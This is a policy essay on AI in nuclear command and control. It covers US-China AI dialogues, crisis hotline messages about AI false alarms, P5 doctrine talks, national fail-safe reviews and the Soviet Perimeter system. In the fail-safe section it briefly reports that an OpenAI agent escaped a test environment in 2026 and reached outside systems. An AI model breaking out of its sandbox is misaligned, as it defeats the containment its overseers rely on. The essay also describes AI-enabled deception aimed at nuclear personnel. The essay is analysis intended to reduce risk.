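Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is much less clear whether the formal dialogue took place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had summarised Bessent's plans as a new dialogue in Shenzhen, so officials might count the leaders' conversation as that dialogue. Five days later, a caption to an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin (2026) still described the next dialogue as due in November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session, published results from one, or said that the incident channel was working.

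Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, saying they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle concerns the use of weapons and does not settle who would answer a hotline call. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

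### A corrupted warning picture

Such a channel would have to handle incidents like this hypothetical one. A country installs AI that merges satellite and radar data in its warning centre. The software reports missiles launched from the sea, and the country sends bombers into the air and mobile launchers out of their garrisons. The rival's satellites detect the launchers moving. Officers then check the satellite and radar data separately and find no missiles. Engineers trace the error to a corrupted component but cannot tell whether the cause was an accident or sabotage.

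| Possible message | What the sender would fear revealing | What the receiver could do |
|---|---|---|
| Our forces moved because of a false alarm and are returning to base | That its warning system can fail | Hold its own forces still and watch whether the others return |
| Have you launched anything, or are you about to? | What its sensors show, and that it doubts them | Deny an attack, or give details of a test that the sensors may have misread |
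| Our warning is unreliable until Friday, so please postpone your missile tests | A period when a real attack might go unnoticed | Postpone the tests, or use the gap |
| This component failed when it received this kind of data | How to make the system fail again | Look for the same flaw in its own software, or learn to cause it |

The first message is probably the best. The sender admits a fault without revealing where it lies, and the receiver can check the movement of the launchers, which concerns it most. But a government preparing to attack might also blame its software for unusual activity, so the receiver would have good reason to keep its forces ready until the launchers were back in their garrisons. A third such message in a month would be harder to believe, and alarming even if it were true.

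The message should probably not speculate about the cause. If the sender hinted at sabotage, a message meant to calm the receiver would become an accusation that the receiver could not disprove. If the receiver had corrupted the component, it would learn from the hint that the operation had worked. The sender could investigate first and raise the matter later through diplomats.

Timing limits what any of these messages can do. Johnson's answer to Kosygin's threat took about fifty minutes, and a missile from Russia takes about thirty to reach the United States. A telephone call would be faster, but if the caller still thought the missiles were real, the other side's denial would do little to reassure them, because an attacker would deny it too. The channel would be much more useful in the hours after officers recognised the error, when one country's forces were still out of position and the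 other was deciding how to respond.

The message must also reach the officers watching the launchers. A treasury or trade ministry would have to pass it on to them, and Norway's 1995 notice of a rocket launch went astray at a similar point inside the Russian government. A military line would be safer, with a copy to the AI channel if both governments wanted one. The two militaries could agree in advance on a short form that gives the time of the fault, the forces affected and the sender's next steps. They could also allow a duty officer to confirm receipt without commenting on the contents. This would be easier for Beijing than a conversation, because the officer would not need a political decision before answering.

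## Talks on nuclear doctrine, from the Vienna seminars to the P5 process

A duty officer could better understand a message about a false alarm if the sender's government had already explained how its warning system works. Exchanging doctrine on automation would provide that explanation in peacetime. Governments have exchanged doctrine on conventional forces in Europe, and the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have exchanged nuclear doctrine since 2009. The European states also had to report on troops and exercises, and other states could check those reports. The nuclear talks have mostly consisted of prepared statements, so it is much harder to tell what they achieved.

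### The Vienna seminars

In January 1990, two months after the Berlin Wall opened, military leaders from 35 states in the conference that had produced the Helsinki Final Act met in Vienna for a three-week seminar on doctrine. The White House press secretary announced that they would discuss military policies, forces and budgets (Fitzwater, 1990, *Statement Press Secretary Fitzwater Vienna Meeting*). General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first American presentation, and the Soviet chief of the general staff also spoke.

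The agenda linked doctrine to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces. The Warsaw Pact had declared in 1987 that its doctrine was purely defensive, but NATO had little reason to believe this. In Vienna, Western officers could ask why a defensive army needed so many tanks so far forward, and their governments could compare the answer with later evidence from satellites and inspections.

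It is harder to establish what the officers learned. In the Vienna Document of 1990, the governments of the Helsinki conference, which later became the OSCE, wrote that the discussions had encouraged them and that they would hold another seminar in spring 1991. Every government had to approve that sentence, which does not identify anything the officers understood better afterwards. The decision to meet again is slightly better evidence, but relations were improving so fast that another meeting was easy to agree to.

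The second seminar was delayed until October 1991. By then the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and some of what the generals had presented the year before was obsolete. A briefing on software could become outdated just as quickly, without any public event from which the audience could tell.

Later seminars were larger and shorter. In January 1998, some 350 representatives of 54 states attended a three-day seminar, according to the OSCE's *Seminar on defence policies and military doctrines concludes in Vienna* (1998). If the delegations had shared three eight-hour days equally, each would have had less than half an hour. In 2021 General Tod Wolters, NATO's top commander in Europe, told another OSCE seminar that fact-based communication helps states avoid misperceptions. Seminars can correct mistakes about a rival's intentions but cannot change those intentions, so Russia's deliberate full-scale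 invasion of Ukraine a year later does not refute his claim.

### What the Vienna Document makes states report

Governments have revised the Vienna Document several times, and its rules have become stricter. The Helsinki rule of 1975 called for 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops (Darilek, 1998). The 2011 edition requires 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops, and the host must invite observers if at least 13,000 take part. Each year, states also report the organisation, location, personnel and major weapons of their forces, and describe their defence policy and doctrine in writing, including any changes. A state worried by a neighbour's unusual military activity can request an explanation, which is due within 48 hours.

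Russia found ways around these rules and then ignored them. In 2017 it announced that about 12,700 troops would take part in its Zapad exercise with Belarus, just below the number that requires observers, but Western governments believed the true figure was far higher. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering on its border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks.

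The Vienna Document could not stop the invasion, but it made Russia's silence conspicuous because everyone knew that an answer was due and when. A doctrine briefing on automation would have that effect only if governments agreed beforehand which questions each had to answer. The Vienna Document covers conventional forces, so it does not apply to nuclear command itself.

### The P5 process

The P5 process grew out of a narrower proposal in 2008, when the British defence secretary, Des Browne, offered to host a technical conference of the five countries' nuclear laboratories on how to verify disarmament. Most participants at the first meeting, in London in 2009, were policy officials instead, and they also discussed doctrine, definitions and nuclear accidents. *Overcoming disunity* (Hoell and Persbo, 2020) describes what followed, drawing on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts.

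The five governments held formal conferences most years until 2016 but none in 2017 or 2018, when relations were poor. Senior officials met in December 2021 and agreed on the statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *The Potential of the P5 Process* (Countryman, 2025) reports that after Russia invaded Ukraine, the meetings became less frequent and the participants were two ranks lower. Countryman, a former American assistant secretary of state, adds that some participants find talks at this level more substantive.

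The next table lists some of the meetings. It draws on Hoell and Persbo and on official texts collected in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026). The last row comes from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

| Meeting | Subject | Public account |
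|---|---|---|
| London, September 2009 | Verification, doctrine, definitions, accidents | Joint statement |
| Washington, June 2012 | Disarmament and verification; a tour of the centre that handles launch notices | Joint statement |
| New York, October 2019 | Doctrine | Officials' later descriptions |
| Riyadh, February 2024, and Geneva, July 2024 | Not stated | Short Russian notices that the meetings took place |
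| Dubai, December 2024 | Doctrine | Chinese press release |
| Two meetings under British chairmanship, late 2025 | Doctrine, perceptions of risk, ways to reduce it | A paragraph in a British report |
| New York, October 2026 | Doctrine and posture | None; diplomats spoke anonymously |

The P5 process's most tangible product is a glossary of nuclear terms. The governments discussed shared definitions in 2009, set up a working group in 2011 and published the first edition in 2015. It disappointed many non-nuclear states because it borrowed definitions from existing glossaries and omitted terms related to disarmament. An official from one of the five replied that agreeing to use an old definition still reduces differences in how states interpret a term. That is a reasonable defence, but the pace is discouraging for anyone who hopes to add AI terms. If a definition of "decision support" also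 took six years to negotiate, the software it described might no longer be in use.

Hoell and Persbo also describe how the October 2019 doctrine meeting worked. The governments sent one another their doctrines beforehand, and at the meeting each gave a short statement and answered the others' questions. The governments had planned a second session for November but postponed it because one country's experts were unavailable, and it had still not taken place by July 2020.

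Officials from all five countries told Hoell and Persbo that these talks had "immense value" in clearing up misunderstandings. One recalled that an answer would sometimes prompt the reaction "Ah, that's what you meant!" But when the five governments met in London in 2020, they declined the chance to give examples. Hoell and Persbo think the governments wanted to avoid embarrassing one another, and recommend that they publish three examples.

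Officials from rival governments that agreed on little else praised the talks, which gives their praise some weight. Their accounts are good evidence of how the meetings ran and whether officials thought them worth attending. But the officials had an interest in defending their own work, and none of their statements shows that a government changed its view of a rival. Major disagreements remained after a decade of meetings. Western officials still questioned what China's growing arsenal meant for its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, while Chinese officials still called the promise perfectly clear.

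A government could collect better evidence with little effort. Before a briefing, its analysts would write down what they believed about the rival's doctrine and how sure they were, and afterwards they would record what had changed. The government could keep the notes secret for years and still use them later to check whether the talks had changed the analysts' views, though not whether the new views were correct.

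### Whether AI has been on the agenda

AI has probably never been a formal subject of the P5 process. The official accounts of the meetings since 2024 mention doctrine and strategic risk but not AI. In April 2026, shortly before the NPT review conference, Sahil Shah wrote in the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* that the five states had no structured discussion of AI. France, which chaired the process later that year, listed strategic risk, nuclear testing and material for weapons among its priorities, but not AI. An official may well have raised AI under another heading, and outsiders cannot rule that out for the New York meeting in October.

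Experts from the same five countries discussed AI in nuclear command at an unofficial roundtable in Geneva in December 2023, which the Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes as separate from the governments' process. In May 2024, the State Department's Paul Dean said that a pledge of human control would be "very welcome in a P5 context", according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Dean was asking for P5 discussions of AI to begin, and Countryman was still listing AI as a topic to add ten months later.

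Some specialists would rather keep AI off the agenda of high-level nuclear talks. In *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, Rand (2024) warns that a state might refuse to discuss command systems until it won concessions on weapons that threaten its forces. Vague talk about AI could also feed fears of an arms race, particularly if few of the diplomats understand the technology. Rand suggests starting in a separate forum with a narrow technical subject, such as the use of AI to analyse satellite images for verification.

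The NPT review conference of May 2026 shows that the first danger is real. It was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and a dispute over a sentence about Iran was one of the main reasons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). But this is a stronger argument against negotiating a joint text on AI than against explaining national practice, which requires no agreed wording. Satellite imagery would be an easier subject, but discussing it successfully would not reveal how a rival's warning centre works. Shah's proposal to include technologists in the delegations would address the lack of expertise more directly.

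### Geneva and Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation. American officials had said beforehand that they did not expect a joint statement, and there was none. In their separate summaries, Washington complained about China's misuse of AI and Beijing complained about American restrictions on its technology industry, but neither government mentioned nuclear weapons.

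The United States and China held no second round before Biden left office. Biden and Xi agreed six months after Geneva that humans should control nuclear decisions, and the dialogue may have helped. But Washington had also been asking publicly for such a statement, so the timing is weak evidence that the dialogue contributed.

The declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 has more political weight, because leaders have never met within the P5 process. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. Three of its four points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. The fourth repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue "on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but does not mention AI.

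On the eve of the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) listed outcomes that would be useful, including a three-way commitment to human control, a senior channel on AI and nuclear risk, and national fail-safe reviews. The declaration contains none of them. The Initiative, an American non-profit, had also advised modest expectations and said that a commitment to talk, with clear instructions to officials, would be significant. The leaders committed to talk but published no instructions.

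By early December no government appeared to have announced a date, a delegation or an agenda. Recent precedents are poor. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), China did not follow up a November 2023 meeting on arms control, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington broke off its talks with Moscow over the invasion of Ukraine. One small encouraging sign is that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts in their arsenals. AI in nuclear forces could fit under "nuclear risks" if any of the three governments raised it, and Washington and Beijing could also raise it in the AI dialogue they agreed on in September.

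### What a briefing on automation would contain

No government has published a model for such a briefing, so the outline below is a suggestion. It is meant to cover what a rival most needs to know without helping it to attack.

| Subject | What officials would explain | What they would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| People and machines | Which steps software performs, who reviews its output and who can reject it | Program code, crew names and locations |
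| Sensor data | Whether officers can see separate readings or only a merged picture | Gaps in coverage and the faintest launch a sensor can detect |
| Testing | Who approves a new program, whether the testers are independent of its developers, and which changes require a new test | Test data, results and known faults |
| Alert levels | Whether software can raise the readiness of any force by itself, and who can lower it again | The exact signals that lead to a higher alert |
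| Updates | Which of these answers have changed since the last briefing | Installation dates and technical details |

The row on alert levels may be the most valuable. During the false alarm of June 1980, a duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines, and a rival might have seen that activity without knowing the reason. If software could now give the same order, a fault might set off visible preparations for war before any officer had looked at the evidence. A government could say that only people raise alert levels without revealing what would persuade them. If it also published the exact signals that would raise the alert level, an enemy could imitate them to exhaust the crews, or stay just below the threshold in a real attack.

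Shah calls the current doctrine exchanges "largely static" and proposes that each state describe how it understands another's doctrine, so that the other can correct it. For example, Chinese officers might say they think the American promise to keep a human in the loop still allows software to remove options before the president sees them. The Americans would have to confirm this, deny it or decline to answer. The Chinese would learn more from any of these responses than from hearing the promise again.

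Shah also suggests that officials walk through an imaginary crisis. It could start with one satellite indicating a launch while the radars show nothing, and each delegation would explain who examines the discrepancy and what happens to its forces in the meantime. Delegations would find it harder to answer that question with a slogan. The audience could not verify a state's answer, but it could compare the answer with how that state's forces behave in exercises and with what the state says a year later.

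Messmer (2026), of the British think tank Chatham House, suggested before the Trump-Xi summit in May that the two leaders share their fears about AI and nuclear escalation. That would be an easier start, since a government can describe its worries about a rival's software before it says anything about its own. It would still have to be careful, because describing a fear in detail can reveal a weakness.

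### Rehearsed answers, intelligence and delay

Critics have called the P5 process a "talking shop", and Browne himself later said that it had become a cartel. The critics suspect that officials read out approved lines and that the nuclear powers use the meetings to look busy while they put off disarmament. A security service would also suspect foreign delegates of coming to collect intelligence.

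The complaints that these talks are rehearsed and that they enable spying partly weaken each other, because officials who only repeat published policy reveal little to a spy. Some risk remains even with a careful script, because a delegate's questions show what their government already knows and a refusal to answer shows what it wants to protect. Submitting written questions in advance would give each side time to decide what it could safely disclose, but it would also make the answers more rehearsed.

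The complaint about delay is more serious, because a government could cite its attendance as proof of responsibility while automating whatever it liked. Countryman proposes nine or ten meetings a year, each on one main topic, with no attempt at a joint statement. He says the disarmament officials in the five ministries are not overworked. A fixed schedule would make stalling easier to see. Skipping the joint statement would leave more time for questions, but it would give outsiders even less to judge the talks by. Governments could publish the questions and say which ones each delegation had answered, without publishing the answers.

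Defenders of the talks point to shared terms and personal contacts. The talks have produced a glossary, though slowly, and Countryman wrote in 2025 that they had been the only meaningful contact between Russian and Western nuclear officials since the invasion of Ukraine. An officer who has heard a rival explain its alert procedures may be slower to assume the worst when that rival's forces move in an unusual way. But personal contacts did not help the American ambassador in Beijing after the Hainan collision of 2001. Contacts are more useful if their governments have authorised them to answer, and officials could agree on that authorisation at the same meetings.

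## National fail-safe reviews and sharing their findings

A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of how accident, mistake or disobedience could lead to the use of its nuclear weapons, and of how to prevent that. Someone must look for errors in a command system before officials can honestly tell a rival how it copes with them. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear planning to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum about bombers that would take off on warning but not fly on to their targets without a specific order. If a bomber's radio broke, the crew would hear no order and turn back, so the failure would not lead to an attack.

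### What a review examines

Some safeguards prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* gives the examples of permissive action links, which are coded locks, and the two-person rule, under which nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone. Other safeguards, such as a physical switch that prevents detonation even if other safety steps fail, guard against accidents. Neither kind helps much against a false warning, because if a president believes the warning and orders a launch, the order is genuine and the crews will have the right codes.

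AI adds mostly to this last danger. An intruder might alter the radar data that a program receives, or the program might misread good data. The European Leadership Network wants reviewers to check whether data or outputs could be corrupted, who is responsible for them, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It also cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in 2026 and reached outside systems. Reviewers can test whether barriers keep an AI tool away from data and functions it doesn't need, though the incident doesn't show that a language model could break into nuclear command.

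A review limited to software would still miss attacks aimed at the people who run nuclear forces. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* and warn that attackers could use AI and commercial data to identify these people, then send each of them a tailored deceptive message on a personal phone, where no employer would see it.

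To see how a review might proceed, take a program that merges satellite and radar data. The government first sets the scope, and if it covers only weapons and launch orders, nobody will examine the program at all. It then appoints reviewers from outside the organisation that runs the system. This is difficult because most people who understand such software work for the armed forces or their contractors. The reviewers need access to the code, the training data, the records of past alarms and the officers on duty. A red team, whose members play the attacker, feeds false radar tracks into a copy of the system and watches whether the officers notice. (A copy is safer, since a training tape on the live system caused the alarm of 1979.)

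The reviewers report what went wrong and any disagreements among themselves, and someone with the budget for repairs has to make them. The review then has to be repeated, because a later version of the program may fail differently. If engineers updated the program four times a year, a review every 30 years would cover one version in 120.

### The Kirkpatrick review

Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, pressed for the first American fail-safe review. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set it up in 1990 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) is the fullest short account, and is based on a heavily redacted text. Three working groups dealt with security, technology and risk reduction, and five study groups covered narrower subjects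 such as command and control. The committee heard from outside experts, used red teams and considered dissenting views.

The committee had to consider both whether the system would prevent unauthorised use and whether it would carry out a genuine order in time, the two halves of the "always/never" rule. It also examined a coded lock for nuclear weapons at sea and a mechanism to destroy a weapon after a mistaken launch. The study group on destruct mechanisms identified five options, but the public text contains little about what it recommended. One drawback of such a mechanism is that an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy the missiles in flight.

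The published recommendations include better standards for judging whether personnel are reliable, and agreements to consult other states after a nuclear weapons incident. For Russia, the committee listed an overview of the two countries' command structures and a shared lexicon of command terms. Experts now propose similar measures for AI. A paragraph on China remains entirely secret.

*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) credits the committee with more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. Outsiders can trace only one of them with much confidence. The Pentagon's 1994 nuclear policy review and its 1995 report to Congress mentioned plans for coded locks on missile submarines, and the Navy finished installing them in 1996 or 1997. At least one public statement also indicates that the Pentagon clarified some procedures for emergency launch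 messages. The committee may not deserve credit for everything on its list, since at least four of its ideas for reducing risk also appeared in a Pentagon paper of November 1991, while the committee was still at work.

### The review that Congress required in 2021

In December 2021, Congress passed the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Section 1644 ordered an independent review, similar to Kirkpatrick's, of the "safety, security, and reliability" of American nuclear systems. Congress cited new threats in "the cyber, space, and information warfare domains" as the reason. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review said the work would cover weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it.

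The review ended in 2024, and the Pentagon briefed Congress on it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. In October 2025, Berghofer assumed that Congress had not yet heard the results. The Initiative is more likely to know because it worked with Congress on the requirement, but the briefing may have come after Berghofer wrote.

Much less is public about the second review than about the first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review* says that the act called for a federal advisory committee. Berghofer describes the reviewers as "semi-independent", with access to secrets but no role in the nuclear enterprise. Neither source names the reviewers, and the Pentagon appears not to have published even a summary of the findings. By October 2025 the Trump administration had not commented publicly on the review or on what it would do about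 the results.

Public documents also do not establish whether the reviewers examined AI. They are very unlikely to have ignored it completely, because the command responsible for nuclear operations was already promoting AI while they worked. But in 2026 the Initiative called for a "new generation" of reviews that take account of AI, which suggests it does not think the last one settled the matter. This is weak evidence, because the Initiative's staff may not have seen the secret report.

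### Other nuclear-armed states

No other nuclear-armed state is known to have carried out or announced a comprehensive review of this kind. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary who had proposed the laboratories' conference, asked in the House of Lords in March 2023 whether Britain would follow the American example. Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023) records that the defence minister, Baroness Goldie, expressed "absolute confidence" in existing arrangements and declined to describe them in detail for reasons of national security. She also pointed out that even the United States did not hold such reviews regularly, since its last one dated from 1991.

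That was a reasonable point, but the lack of a public review doesn't prove that Britain neglects the subject. A little-known British group appears to monitor and audit weaknesses throughout the deterrent. France's Defence Code sets out its safeguards, which include separating the chain that carries out nuclear orders from the chain responsible for security. France reports on these safeguards to Parliament and updated them in 2024 to deal with threats to information systems. French officials avoid the term "fail-safe", which doesn't translate easily into Chinese or Russian either. Other governments may therefore do similar work under another name, but outsiders cannot judge how thorough or independent it is.

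### The campaign for reviews

Nunn, by then co-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposed in a March 2020 speech that every nuclear-armed state conduct such a review. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* traces the campaign from that speech through the American law to workshops with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. It lists no workshop with Russian partners. Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, helped lead a 2023 appeal but did not sign the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), which has about 75 signatories.

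The signatories include a former commander of India's nuclear forces, a former Pakistani army chief and the president of a Chinese research institute. Their support shows that the idea is respectable in those countries, though their governments may not accept it. The signatories asked the five nuclear powers in the NPT to endorse fail-safe measures around the treaty's review conference in April 2026, but the five appear not to have done so.

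The Rome Declaration of July 2026 called for reviews to reduce the vulnerability of nuclear forces to "unauthorized control or manipulation by AI". Taken literally, that wording is too narrow. It would cover a hostile program that altered a launch order, but perhaps not an authorised program that misidentified a research rocket as a missile.

### What a government could share

In a 2023 essay, which Vandenbroeck appears to reproduce, Nunn and Ernest Moniz, a former American energy secretary, proposed that governments share declassified parts of their reviews through the P5 process. How much this would reassure anyone depends on which parts they share. The judgements in the table are inferences from what each kind of disclosure contains.

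| What the government shares | What a rival learns | Reassurance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a review took place | Someone looked for faults | Slight | Almost none |
| Its method | Who looked, at which systems, and how they tested them | Modest, if the reviewers seem independent | A gap in the scope may show where nobody has looked |
| General lessons | The kinds of fault found and the kinds of repair made | Potentially the most, especially if a lesson is embarrassing | A rival may guess which systems still have the fault |
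| Specific weaknesses | Which component fails, and what makes it fail | Strong evidence of candour, but alarming | Severe until repaired, and sometimes afterwards |

In June 2025, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General disclosed close to the bare minimum about its *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025). The title and date are public, but the contents are not, even in redacted form. The evaluation concerns control of the forces after a nuclear attack, so a rival might reasonably read the title as a sign of preparation to fight a nuclear war rather than to avoid one.

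Publishing a method is more useful because it lets a rival notice omissions. If a government listed its study groups and none dealt with warning software, foreign officials could ask why at the next doctrine meeting. Congress set a precedent for greater openness when it published the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Panel on Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), which examined safety standards and the process for enforcing them. But the safety of a warhead in a fire is easier to discuss openly than the weaknesses of a warning centre.

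Sharing general lessons is probably the best compromise. Suppose a government told its rivals that its officers had accepted false tracks more readily after a long period without errors, and that it now tests the officers every month. The rivals would learn of a problem they might share and a remedy they could copy, without learning what a convincing false track looks like. They could not confirm the story, but a government that only wanted to look good would be less likely to invent an embarrassing one.

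A country should usually wait to disclose specific weaknesses until its engineers have repaired them. Even then, another country may use the same commercial component and may not have repaired it yet. Telling every government at once would let them all start repairs, but it would also show them how to attack countries that had not finished.

A government may find it easier to share more with its allies. Berghofer suggests that the United States, the United Kingdom and France brief their NATO allies, partly in secret sessions, which would be simpler than raising the subject among all members of the NPT. The allies have a legitimate interest, but the briefings would exclude Russia and China, which most need reassurance about these weapons.

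### The precedent of coded locks

Governments have shared some nuclear safety technology before, usually while withholding the most sensitive designs. The United States began fitting coded locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. A Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the idea in a speech in December 1962, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would do something similar. In the 1970s American scientists advised France on its weapons through "negative guidance", listening to French plans and indicating whether they were on the right track. In the 1990s the United States supplied Russia with protective equipment for transporting warheads, and the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety.

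Kirkpatrick's committee wanted to decide such transfers case by case, and Pakistan's case shows why they can be difficult. American newspapers reported in 2007 that Washington had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping Pakistan secure its arsenal, but had not handed over American locks. American officials worried about whether a transfer would be legal and about revealing how their own weapons worked. Pakistani officials suspected that the locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable Pakistan's weapons.

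They would have even more reason to distrust donated software, because functions are easier to hide in it. This favours sharing ideas over products. The idea of a coded lock is safe to publish because a thief still needs the code. A rule that officers must see each sensor's readings separately is also safe to publish. Publishing a flaw in an AI program is riskier, because someone who knows which input makes the program err may need nothing else to exploit it.

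### Whether a secret review helps

Campaigners say that reviews are worthwhile even if governments share none of the findings. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on Confronting the New Nuclear Peril* quotes their argument that every nuclear-armed state has a "vital national interest" in preventing such mistakes. The submarine locks, for example, made an unauthorised launch harder from the day the Navy installed them, whether or not anyone in Moscow knew.

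A state's fail-safe review can make its rival safer even if the rival doesn't know about it. Suppose two rival states each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, and a secret review lets one of them halve its risk. The combined risk falls from about 2 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, so both populations are a quarter safer.

The benefit depends on repairs, however, and few have been publicly documented. A review could also improve the "always" half of the "always/never" rule. If reviewers found that genuine orders might arrive too late, their government might automate more of the chain, which a rival would be unlikely to see as a safety measure. A government might also become too confident in its software after passing its own review.

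Fail-safe reviews do little to reassure other states if the findings stay secret. A state that fears its rival has automated a launch decision will not relax because the rival's officials have inspected their own systems. The European Leadership Network's project page, *Nuclear failsafe review*, calls unilateral reviews the "single best prospect for nuclear risk reduction today". That is plausible for the risk of an accident, because a government can start a review without anyone's agreement, but a secret review does not reduce a rival's fear.

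The United States made part of the first review public when it announced the plan for submarine locks. This gave other governments a specific claim to ask about, which American legislators could check in secret. It could do the same for AI by announcing one completed repair, such as a new way for officers to see the original sensor data, without publishing the fault that made it necessary.

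## Secrecy or disclosure about automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system and survey experiments

A government that publishes the lessons of a fail-safe review wants its rivals to believe that people control its weapons. In some situations it might prefer them to doubt it. An enemy who hopes to prevent retaliation by killing a country's leaders has less reason to try if a machine would launch the missiles anyway. But an automated retaliation system can deter an attack only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. The Soviet Union nevertheless built something close to such a system, called Perimeter, and kept it secret. (Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* had made a joke of this mistake twenty years earlier.)

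### How Perimeter worked

In the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station American Pershing II missiles in Europe, Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation", a surprise strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. The journalist David Hoffman, whose book *The Dead Hand* takes its title from Perimeter's nickname, described this fear in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). Vitalii Kataev, a former official of the Communist Party's defence department, told American interviewers that the missiles could not reach most Soviet silos, so their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. His remarks appear in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon.

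Two specialists have pieced together how the system worked. Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated it for *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, draws on later memoirs and documents. Their accounts differ in places but give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leaders send a "preliminary command". Without it, the missiles are physically unable to carry out a launch order. The command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions hold.
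2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
3. The reserve post checks whether it has lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff.
4. If it has, and there have been explosions, the post can launch command rockets from protected sites. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, they broadcast the order to fire directly to the missiles, which need no action from their local crews.

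American intelligence tracked a test of the system on 13 November 1984 without recognising it, because the two Soviet missiles, fired 40 minutes apart, looked routine. According to Blair, the first was a command rocket that transmitted the order to launch the second from Kazakhstan. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to a 2012 West Hawaii Today profile of Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on it.

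### The dispute over how automatic it was

The main disagreement is about the role of the people in the reserve post. In Hoffman's account, a small crew in a bunker works through a checklist of three conditions before launching the command rockets: permission from above, loss of contact with the leaders, and nuclear explosions. Blair also describes a small team but says that it only carries out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest is automatic. The difference is important because the officers are a safeguard only if they can refuse to launch.

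Soviet insiders contradicted one another even more sharply. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in December 1992 that a system called the Dead Hand could launch every remaining missile after the leaders were dead, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he said the system was switched off and was for use only in a crisis.

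Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, but that it "was never realized". According to Hines and colleagues, Surikov said the chief of the General Staff had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin, the same man who had told the Americans that it existed. A third witness, General Andrian Danilevich, said the military had explored automatic systems but stopped because the systems were too dangerous and unreliable. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that several interviewees nevertheless said the trigger had been deployed.

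These witnesses were recalling secret work years later, and the records of the Korobushin and Surikov interviews are based on notes rather than recordings. Korobushin also spoke in Kataev's office, with Kataev joining in, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate interviews. The 1984 test also leaves the question open because, by Blair's account, the General Staff started the sequence itself. That would show that the rockets and radio links worked, but not that sensors could trigger them.

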